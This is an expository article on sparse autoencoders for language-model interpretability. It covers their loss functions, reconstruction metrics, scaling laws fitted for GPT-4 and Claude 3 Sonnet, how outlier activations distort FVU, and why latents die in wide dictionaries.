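# Sparse-autoencoder feature quality as language models scale

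## What a sparse autoencoder does, and what it means for one to be good

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes the numbers that a language model computes at some point in its processing and rewrites them as a sum of a few components, drawn from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each component stands for one concept a person would recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, so that a list of the active components would show what the model is representing. In 2023 the method worked on very small models. In 2024 Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.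 Researchers disagree about whether the components keep their meaning at such sizes, partly because they use the word "quality" for several different measurements.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It processes the tokens through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from and adds to one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones, and many SAEs work on it for that reason. The language model under study is called the subject model.

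A neuron is one number in a layer's activation. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer transformer that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Although neurons are the obvious unit to examine, a computation is very hard to reason about when its parts respond to such a mix of inputs.

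Researchers turned to SAEs because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but when *d* is large it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This does little harm if most features are absent from most tokens, since overlapping features are then rarely active together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but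 stored more, with some interference, when the features were sparse. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what generalises from these toy networks to real ones, and researchers were still contesting the hypothesis in 2026.

Bricken and colleagues use a simple calculation to show that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Suppose four features, A to D, occur equally often and never together, and each is followed by a different token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has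 not fitted more directions into the space than it has neurons.

If superposition holds, the task is to recover the overlapping directions from the activations alone. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning, and it is solvable only because few features are active at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tackled it with SAEs on two small open models, and Bricken and colleagues did the same on their one-layer transformer. Bricken's team preferred SAEs to stronger algorithms because a powerful enough algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot read out, whereas an SAE has about the same computing power as one of the model's own layers.

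### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two steps. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes a strength for every unit in the dictionary, and the decoder adds up directions in proportion to those strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit is a latent. Its row of $W_{enc}$ is the encoder direction, which decides when the latent fires, and its column of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The number of latents is the dictionary width, and the average number that fire on a token is the L0. Training needs no labels. In the original recipe it minimises

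$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths. Without some pressure towards sparsity a wide dictionary could copy the activation through in any number of meaningless ways. The penalty also needs a guard, because the SAE could dodge it by making $z$ tiny and the decoder directions huge. Lieberum and colleagues hold every decoder direction at length one; Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, instead multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

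Take an activation with two numbers and a dictionary of three directions, $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(-0.6,-0.8)$. Let the encoder use the same directions, with a bias of −0.2 on each latent and no decoder bias. For $x=(3,1)$ the products with the three directions are 3, 1 and −2.6. After the bias and the ReLU, latent 1 fires at 2.8, latent 2 at 0.8, and latent 3 not at all. The reconstruction is

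$$\hat{x} = 2.8\,(1,0) + 0.8\,(0,1) = (2.8,\ 0.8)$$

The L0 on this token is 2, and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

Firing at 3 and 1 would reconstruct the input exactly, but with $\lambda = 0.4$ its loss is 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.60, which is higher than the 0.08 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 1.52 from firing at 2.8 and 0.8. The L1 penalty pulls every strength towards zero, an effect called shrinkage, and here it lowers the strength of each active latent by $\lambda/2$.

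In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the OpenAI study of GPT-4, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK rule keeps the *k* largest strengths, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. In the example, with the bias gone, *k* = 2 reproduces (3, 1) exactly, and *k* = 1 gives (3, 0) with a squared error of 1. The researcher chooses the L0 directly instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it. But every token gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated it is, which Gao and colleagues call probably suboptimal. The JumpReLU design in *Gemma Scope* lets the number vary by giving each latent its own learned threshold, below which it stays off.

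The toy dictionary also shows why sparsity matters. When the encoder with the −0.2 bias receives the activation (−1.2, −1.6), which is twice $d_3$, only latent 3 fires, at 1.8. Three concepts can therefore fit in two dimensions when they occur one at a time. If concepts 1 and 3 occur together, each at strength 1, their directions partly cancel and sum to (0.4, −0.8). Latents 1 and 3 then each fire at 0.2, and the reconstruction is (0.08, −0.16). The squared error is 0.51, on a vector whose squared length is only 0.8.

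### Measuring what the reconstruction leaves out

A squared error of 0.08 means little until one knows how large the activations are. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the reconstruction error by the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

If the average in the example is (0, 0), guessing it for $x=(3,1)$ gives a squared error of 3² + 1² = 10. The L1 reconstruction leaves 0.8% unexplained on that token, and the *k* = 1 reconstruction leaves 10%. The real FVU averages the numerator and denominator over many tokens before dividing. Some papers use a slightly different numerator. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) uses the variance of the error, which gives the same answer only if the errors average to zero. The SAEs that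 Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance (an FVU of 0.35 or less), using an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token.

FVU counts an error in a direction the model never uses as heavily as an equal error in a direction that affects its next prediction. Spliced loss measures how much the errors harm the model's predictions. The researcher runs the subject model, replaces the true activation with $\hat{x}$ partway through, lets the remaining layers finish, and records how much the next-token prediction loss rises above normal. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable across the different places in a layer where they trained SAEs, but the loss rose more when the spliced activation was the residual stream. They conjecture that even a small error there can do considerable harm because all later layers depend on it, while an error in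 one sublayer's output is a small part of the whole.

Many papers convert spliced loss into a percentage, the loss recovered. If $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ the spliced loss and $H_0$ the loss after replacing the activation with zeros, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{orig}-H_0}$$

By this measure, the 4,096-latent dictionary that Bricken and colleagues focus on recovered 79% of what its layer contributes. But the percentage depends heavily on the baseline. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this scale, but the spliced model predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. I think the comparison of computing budgets is the less misleading description.

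*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) splices in the SAE without changing the model's output, by adding the SAE's error back to its reconstruction and holding that error fixed. This is convenient for studying what individual latents do, but it cannot show how much the latents leave out, because the error term contains whatever they miss.

### Latents and features

Early papers used "feature" both for a unit of the SAE and for whatever the subject model represents. Lieberum and colleagues separated the two by calling the SAE unit a "latent". The distinction matters because researchers need evidence that latents correspond to features. A researcher can always identify a latent, since it is a row in one matrix and a column in another. A feature is a property that the subject model represents, and it has proved hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions,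 wrote with one of them in mind (a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron), and warned against becoming attached to it.

Whether two latents match depends on which of their properties are compared. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent by both its pattern of firing and its decoder direction. It proves that two latents can share a decoder direction but never fire together, or fire in exactly the same pattern along orthogonal directions, and that the SAEs can reconstruct the activations without error in both cases. "The same feature" could therefore mean the same direction, the same occasions of firing or the same effect on the output, and researchers who claim that two SAEs found the same features need to specify which they mean.

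### Interpretable, faithful, complete

Bricken and colleagues proposed that a decomposition is useful if people can understand when each unit is active, if its effects on later computation fit that understanding, and if the units together account for much of what the layer does. Three standards follow from this. A latent is *interpretable* if a person can say when it fires, and *faithful* if its role in the computation matches its description. A dictionary is *complete* if nothing important is missing from it.

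One latent from their paper illustrates the standards. The evidence for its interpretability is that it fires mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 25% where the latent barely fires and 98% where it fires strongly, so "Arabic script" describes its strong activations well and its weak ones poorly. To test faithfulness, the researchers set the latent to zero, and the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. When they forced it to a high value, the model's output changed to match. The latent does not capture everything about Arabic script, though. It did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired instead.

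A dictionary can do very well on one standard and fail another. Imagine two-dimensional activations again, centred on zero, with 360 latents whose directions point one degree apart, of which only the single best match fires. Every activation lies within half a degree of some latent's direction, so the FVU is below 0.01% at an L0 of 1. But the description of a latent would be "the activation points at about 137 degrees", which is not a concept. Gao and colleagues make the same point about an infinitely wide dictionary with *k* = 1, which reconstructs perfectly but is, in their words, "completely structure-less and uninteresting". In the opposite case, a dictionary with only the Arabic latent would be fairly interpretable and faithful, but would leave out nearly everything the model represents.

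Interpretability without faithfulness is harder to spot. An SAE is trained on activations without information about how later layers use them, so a latent might track a real regularity in text that the model does not use. Examples of text on which the latent fires cannot rule this out. Testing for it requires an intervention, such as switching the latent off.

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check SAEs against, so they train and compare them using proxy measures. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably lead to better practical performance. FVU and spliced loss mainly measure completeness, not whether anyone can understand the latents. Automated interpretability tests how understandable a latent is by having a language model describe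 it and then try to predict its firing from the description, but this doesn't measure how much of the model the latents cover.

A test combining the two would replace each latent's strength with the value its written description predicts, then measure the spliced loss. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that doing this naively for 100,000 latents on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000. Gao and colleagues tried a cheaper version on GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, using short token patterns instead of English descriptions. It beat a weak baseline based on pairs of adjacent tokens.

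### Three things that can grow

"Scaling SAEs" can mean using a wider dictionary, a larger subject model, or more text to train the SAE. A wider dictionary has room for rarer and narrower concepts. A larger subject model presumably represents more of these concepts, and Gao and colleagues found that it needs a wider dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error. More training text contains more examples of each concept. A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens appears about 400 times in 4 billion tokens and 1,600 times in 16 billion.

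Published comparisons often change two of these at once. In *Gemma Scope*, the SAEs with 16,400 latents trained on 4 billion tokens and those with a million trained on 16 billion, so width grew 64-fold while data grew only fourfold, and the tokens per latent fell from roughly 244,000 to 15,000. The SAEs in between, with about 33,000 to 524,000 latents, all trained on 8 billion tokens. Comparing them is cleaner, although the data per latent still falls as width grows. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, with 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens, had about 2,500 tokens per latent. If a very wide dictionary has worse latents than a narrow one, the width itself may not be the cause.

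## How reconstruction error falls as dictionaries and models grow

For a given subject model, reconstruction error falls smoothly as the dictionary widens, so researchers can estimate the error of a large SAE from the errors of smaller ones. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas relating error to dictionary width. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, up to GPT-4 itself. For the GPT-4 series, they used residual-stream activations from five sixths of the way through the model, on passages of 64 tokens. They rescaled every activation to length one before training, then divided the squared error by the error of always guessing the mean, so their "normalised" error is the FVU of the rescaled activations.

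### Error against training compute

Suppose a researcher has a fixed budget for training an SAE and wants the lowest error it can buy. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $L$ is the normalised error and $C$ is the SAE's training compute, as a fraction of the compute that OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4. The constant 0.09 is the irreducible error, a floor that the formula approaches but never reaches. The rest is the reducible error. It equals 0.056 when $C=1$, which would mean spending as much on the SAE as on GPT-4's pretraining. The exponent sets the rate of progress: ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by $10^{-0.084}$, or 0.82.

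At a compute of $C = 10^{-5}$, which is within the range Gao and colleagues plotted, the reducible error is 0.147 and the total error is 0.237. Halving the reducible error would take $2^{1/0.084}$, or about 3,800, times as much compute. That is nearly 4% of GPT-4's pretraining compute for one SAE at one layer, and the total error would still be 0.16. This estimate is also a long extrapolation from a fit that the smallest SAEs already deviate from.

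Gao and colleagues doubt that reconstruction error is the right way to compare SAEs. A language model's loss matters however the model achieves it, because people use the model for its predictions, but they use an SAE for its latents, and its error is only a check on them. Low error is also easier to reach with a wider dictionary, because the choice of which latents fire carries more information. With 32 active latents, that choice can encode about 360 bits per token in a dictionary of 32,768 and about 650 in one of 16.8 million, not counting how strongly each latent fires. Some of the fall in error comes from this extra capacity, whether or not the latents are any better.

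### Width and sparsity together

The researchers therefore also trained SAEs to convergence, the point where more training barely lowers the error. This shows the best reconstruction that their method can reach at each width, whatever the cost. For GPT-4 they fitted one formula to the number of latents $n$ and the number active per token $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

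In the first term, the fit gives −0.50 for the constant $\alpha$, 0.26 for $\beta_k$, −0.017 for $\beta_n$ and −0.042 for $\gamma$. In the second term, $\zeta$ is −1.32 and $\eta$ is −0.085. The formula is easier to read after collecting the terms in $n$:

$$L(n,k) = \underbrace{0.61\,k^{0.26}\;n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)}}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{0.27\,k^{-0.085}}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the overall scale of the reducible error, and $\beta_n$ gives the tiny effect of width when only one latent may fire. Most of the benefit of width comes through $\gamma$, which makes the error fall faster with width when more latents may fire at once. A larger $k$ reduces the error in any dictionary with more than about 500 latents, because $\gamma$ outweighs the positive $\beta_k$ there. The coefficient $\zeta$ sets the height of the error floor, and $\eta$ lowers it slowly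 as $k$ rises.

Shrinking the reducible error to a fraction $r$ of its original value requires a dictionary $r^{-1/b}$ times as wide, where $b = 0.017+0.042\ln k$. The table lists this multiplier for three values of $k$.

| Active latents, $k$ | Exponent, $b$ | Irreducible error | Widening that cuts reducible error by 10% | Widening that halves reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 1.9 times | 71 times |
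| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 1.6 times | 23 times |
| 512 | 0.279 | 0.157 | 1.5 times | 12 times |

A GPT-4 dictionary with 131,072 latents and $k=128$ has a predicted error of 0.336, of which 0.159 is reducible and 0.177 is irreducible. Making the dictionary 23 times wider, with about 3 million latents, halves the reducible part but lowers the total only to 0.256, a reduction of less than a quarter. Doubling $k$ to 256 at the original width lowers the predicted error to 0.302, about the same as tripling the width with $k$ unchanged, but it makes the description of every token less sparse.

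The formula holds only while $k$ is small compared with the dimension of the activations. As $k$ approaches that dimension, reconstruction becomes trivial, since a full set of directions can rebuild any vector. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the trends bend sharply at $k=512$.

### Why there seems to be a floor

Gao and colleagues included an irreducible term because the curves fitted much better with it. They had not expected one because an SAE with unlimited latents could in principle reproduce every activation exactly, whereas text is partly unpredictable, so a language model cannot reduce its loss to zero.

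Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some of them close to noise. To see how SAEs perform on noise, they trained SAEs with $k=32$ on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors. The exponent was about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations, which have the same number of dimensions. Halving the error requires a dictionary 14 times wider at an exponent of 0.26 and 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times wider at 0.04, so the error on noise looks constant over any range of widths that someone could train.

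The floor may therefore be a very slow decline that the fit cannot distinguish from a flat line. The two GPT-4 formulas also give different values for the floor, 0.09 from the compute formula and 0.157 from the joint formula even at $k=512$. Neither value is a measured limit, and predictions become less certain as the reducible error gets close to them.

### The cost of training

The compute for training an SAE grows roughly with its width multiplied by the number of training tokens, and a wider dictionary also needs more tokens. In the GPT-4 series, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grew as about $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the dictionary width, though they warn that the individual fits are noisy. On that estimate, the 23-fold widening in the example needs about 8 times as many tokens and about 180 times as much compute, and tokens per latent fall to a third.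 Gao and colleagues point out that tokens per latent can't keep falling forever, because each latent would eventually receive almost no training signal.

Large SAEs also need a lot of memory, so OpenAI split its 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE into 512 parts across its hardware. It also wrote code that skips inactive latents. In theory this cuts computation by up to a factor of six, since most of the remaining computation is the encoder's pass over the whole dictionary.

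Covering every layer of a model multiplies the number of SAE parameters. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team released SAEs for all 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. Each SAE has about 82,000 latents for activations of 5,120 dimensions, so its encoder and decoder have about 840 million parameters. The full set has about 54 billion, twice as many as the model itself, even though these dictionaries are narrow compared with those in the GPT-4 experiments.

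### Larger subject models need wider dictionaries

Gao and colleagues also varied the subject model, training SAEs of various widths with $k$ fixed at 32 on models in the GPT-4 series, whose pretraining compute spans several orders of magnitude. At any fixed width, the error was higher for larger subject models. Their exponent was also worse, so each doubling of width removed a smaller share of the error.

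One plausible reason is that larger models represent more features, so a dictionary of a given width covers a smaller share of them. The fixed $k$ may also contribute, because 32 latents are a tighter restriction for a larger model if it has more features active on a typical token. In the joint formula, error falls more slowly with width at low $k$, at least for GPT-4. The penalty might be milder if $k$ were raised along with the size of the subject model, but the result for a fixed $k$ is the relevant one for anyone who wants descriptions to stay equally short.

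The publicly released SAEs have not widened much with their subject models. The 27-billion-parameter model in *Qwen-Scope* is more than thirteen times as large as the 2-billion-parameter model, but its dictionary is only 2.5 times as large (80,000 latents versus 32,000). For both models, the Qwen Team set the dictionary width at 16 times the dimension of the activations and used 50 or 100 active latents. If the GPT-4 pattern holds for Qwen models, the larger model's SAEs should have higher error.

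### The 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4

OpenAI lacked the compute to train its largest SAE to convergence, so it could not include that SAE in the consistent series used to fit the width formula. Some of the SAE's remaining error may come from stopping training early.

The comparison of the spliced GPT-4 to a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute relies on the fact that a language model's loss falls predictably as pretraining compute rises. The percentage is the compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced model, divided by the compute used to pretrain the original GPT-4.

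Suppose the loss of ordinary models is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$. A model with a tenth of the compute then has a loss about 12% higher. An SAE that raises the loss by 12% therefore scores 10%, one that raises it by 5% scores 38%, and one that raises it by 1% scores 82%. Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute because loss falls slowly as compute increases.

The figure measures how well the model predicts ordinary text on average, so the spliced GPT-4 need not have the same abilities as the smaller model with the same loss. The two could fail on different tasks, because the spliced model has lost information the SAE failed to reconstruct, while the smaller model never learned certain things. The figure also covers only one SAE at one layer. Replacing the activations at many layers would add error at each one.

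OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), suggests that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of latents. At $k=128$, the joint formula predicts an error of 0.231 with 16.8 million latents, 0.199 with a billion and 0.182 with a trillion. These extrapolations go well beyond the data, but they suggest that after a few tens of millions of latents, widening the dictionary would not remove most of the remaining error. A wider dictionary might still find more concepts, since a rare concept adds very little to the average error.

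### How a small FVU can hide a large loss

FVU doesn't measure how much the subject model relies on each direction. Gao and colleagues found a clear example of this problem at the first token of each passage in GPT-2 small, where the activation in most layers is more than ten times as long as at other tokens. The SAEs reconstructed this activation very well by normalised error, yet splicing in the reconstruction harmed predictions more at the first token than elsewhere. The large activation probably gives attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens, a default target when no other token is relevant. Most of the activation's length would then serve later tokens, and only a small part would matter for the prediction at the first token.

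Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how such outliers distort FVU for whole models. The outliers, called massive activations, make the activations vary mostly along one direction, the first principal component or PC1. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the total splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{PC1} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{content}$$

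Here "content" means everything outside PC1, the dominant direction. An SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the content error is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported FVU. A reported FVU of 1% would therefore correspond to a content error of about 33% in GPT-2, where $w_1$ was 0.97, and about 3.3% in Gemma 2 9B, where it was 0.70. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's own SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained.

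Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations without the PC1 component and added the component back to the output unchanged. At the same sparsity, the content error fell by up to 33.9%, and the damage from splicing in the reconstruction fell by up to 44%. So the dominant direction affects training as well as making the score look better. Their SAEs were small, with four latents per dimension and a training set of 5 million tokens, and outside Qwen-2.5-7B the content error fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%. The measurement problem is more general, because FVU figures from two subject models are not comparable unless both teams removed or scaled down the outliers. Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to length one, which makes their comparison across subject-model sizes less vulnerable to this problem.

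FVU and spliced loss can also respond differently to a change in sparsity within one model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with an L0 of 80 or 160. The higher L0 made little difference to the variance explained but generally improved the spliced loss. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law linking reconstruction error to spliced loss when they held $k$ fixed and changed only the width, but the relationship could fail when they changed $k$ on an already trained SAE. Reconstruction error predicts spliced loss best within a single family of SAEs trained in the same way at the same sparsity.

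### How Anthropic sized its dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used scaling laws to plan three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. They trained all three on the residual stream at the middle layer. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the inner layer of the model's feed-forward blocks, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run there, and they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts.

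The researchers first trained many SAEs, varying the number of latents and training steps while keeping other settings fixed. For each compute budget, they looked for the combination with the lowest training loss. That loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best numbers of latents and steps also rose as power laws, with latents rising somewhat faster. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the tokens needed for convergence grow more slowly than the dictionary, although the two teams were optimising different things.

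Templeton's team then used the fits to choose the training length of the 34-million-latent run to minimize loss for the compute available. The best learning rate also fell predictably as compute budgets grew. The team extrapolated that trend to the large runs and tried a narrow range of rates around the prediction.

They used the original loss from the previous section, squared error plus an L1 penalty, which can fall because reconstruction improves, because activations become smaller or fewer, or both. In their experience, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents and to do better on other measures, but they call the loss an imperfect proxy and have little confidence that it is the best one. For the finished SAEs they publish only the bounds on variance explained and L0 given earlier. These are the same for all three widths, so they don't show how much the error fell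 between 1 million and 34 million latents. That comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because a larger share of latents had stopped firing in the wider dictionaries.

### The largest published efforts

Since 2024 most new SAEs have been for open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer of its subject models, as does Llama Scope, a suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope* covers every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, but only selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven Qwen models, including two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The table lists these with the commercial models and some smaller experiments that have reported reconstruction errors.

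| SAEs | Subject model | Dictionary width | L0 | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 | FVU of 0.35 or less |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, size undisclosed | 16 million | not stated | spliced loss equal to 10% of pretraining compute |
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 | 16,400 to 1 million | varies | varies by layer |
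| *Gemma Scope 2* | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | varies | varies | varies; FVU outside PC1 about 2.1 times the total |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | varies | varies | varies by layer |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, up to 35 billion parameters | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | varies by layer |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B (also 4B and 8B) | 16,000 and 65,000 | 80 and 160 | varies by layer |
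| Delisle and Tan | ten models, up to Llama 3.1 70B | four times the activation's dimension | 64 | 0.12 to 0.33 outside PC1 |

The figure for *Gemma Scope 2* outside PC1 comes from Delisle and Tan, who found that normalising the activations, as some other releases do, substantially reduces the gap. As a different precaution, the Qwen Team discarded activations of extreme length during training.

Llama 3.1 70B is the largest subject model in the table with a published size. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet may be larger, but their developers have not published their sizes. None of the subject models is among the strongest of 2026. Applying the fitted laws to the strongest models means extrapolating from an older model to ones that differ in size, and possibly in design and training. The subject-size sweep suggests their error would be higher at the same width and sparsity, but it covers only one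 model family.

The open releases also show that a wider dictionary does not always reconstruct better. He and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of the attention layers in Qwen3-1.7B. At the same L0, SAEs with 65,000 latents recovered the model's performance less consistently across layers than those with 16,000. At one early layer, the wider SAEs also explained relatively little of the variance. The researchers suspect that the wider dictionary broke stable features into inconsistent fragments. Insufficient tuning could also explain the results, because they used the same learning rate for both widths. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. The smooth scaling laws describe SAEs whose training settings were tuned for each size.

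### The same error with different latents

A team can use the scaling laws to forecast how well an SAE will reconstruct activations before training it, and to judge when more width is no longer worth the money. The laws do not establish that the latents improve. Gao and colleagues found that wider dictionaries for GPT-2 small generally scored better on their other measures, such as whether single latents matched known concepts. But width and error changed together in those comparisons, so the results cannot show that lower error made the latents better.

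Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, held the error constant instead. They trained SAEs on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B that differed only in the encoder's scoring rule. Each had 65,536 latents, with an average of 80 active, and was trained on the same 500 million tokens. The standard rule multiplies the activation by the encoder direction, so a longer activation gets a higher score even if it points the same way. The alternative depends mostly on the angle between the two, and the weight given to length is learned during training.

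The standard SAE explained 77.0% of the variance and the version with separately adjusted latents explained 77.1%. The two also had almost identical effects on the subject model's predictions. The researchers then classified examples from eight datasets labelled with concepts such as the language of a text, using only the best latent for each dataset. Accuracy was 67% with the standard SAE and 81% with the other version, averaged over three training runs of each.

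The result depends on which concepts are tested. Most of the advantage came from detecting human and programming languages, although about 9 points remained without those tasks, and the standard SAE was 3.5 points better on sentiment. The two dictionaries also did about equally well on another measure of quality. When a language model judged whether it could describe latents well enough to predict when they fire, about 20% passed in each dictionary. Still, the two SAEs would appear at the same point on any plot of error against width and sparsity, even though one has latents that match the tested concepts much more often.

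## Latents that never fire and latents that fire almost always

Scaling laws use a dictionary's nominal width, but many latents in a very wide dictionary may never fire. Those latents add nothing to reconstruction and still take up memory and computing time. Other latents fire on a tenth or more of all tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each latent represents one specific concept.

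### Dead latents and rare ones

Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens at the end of training. Gao and colleagues used the same threshold and also applied it during training to pick out latents for repair.

A latent that fails this test may be rare rather than dead. Suppose it fires on a concept whose occurrences are independent and average one per 10 million tokens. The chance that it never fires in the sample is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. For a concept that averages one occurrence per million tokens, the chance is $e^{-10}$, or 0.005%. Real concepts cluster within documents, which makes it more likely that a sample misses them. Gao and colleagues found that the most common firing rate falls as latents are added at a fixed $k$, so mistaking rare latents for dead ones matters more in wider dictionaries. Testing on 100 million tokens would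 resolve most cases near the threshold.

### How a latent dies

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes. Take an SAE with the L1 penalty, and a latent $i$ with encoder direction $w_i$, bias $b_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$ of length one. On a token where the latent fires, the gradient of the loss with respect to its strength is

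$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \lambda - 2\,(x-\hat{x})\cdot d_i$$

The penalty pushes the latent's strength down by a constant $\lambda$, while the reconstruction error pushes it up in proportion to the error remaining along $d_i$. If that remaining error is below $\lambda/2$, training weakens the latent, partly by lowering its bias, so it fires on fewer tokens.

Eventually $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ may be negative for every activation in the training data. The ReLU's output $z_i$ is then always zero, and a small change to $w_i$ or $b_i$ leaves it at zero, so the encoder's gradient is zero. The decoder's gradient is proportional to $z_i$, so it is zero too. The latent can then recover only if something other than its own weights changes, such as a bias that all the latents share. TopK has no penalty, but a latent that never ranks among the $k$ strongest gets no gradient for the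 same reason.

The SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained had a cluster of latents that fired extremely rarely and had nearly identical encoder directions. A later note in Anthropic's interpretability publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread, explains the shared direction. These SAEs subtracted a bias from every activation before encoding it, so neurons that were barely active still gave the encoder a steady nonzero input. Encoder weights of the opposite sign to those inputs acted as an extra negative bias. Whenever a training step weakened a latent, it both lowered the latent's own bias and strengthened those weights, which pushed all the dying latents in the same direction.

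### The width that remains

The effective width of a dictionary is the number of latents still alive.

| Subject model | Nominal width | Share dead | Effective width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |
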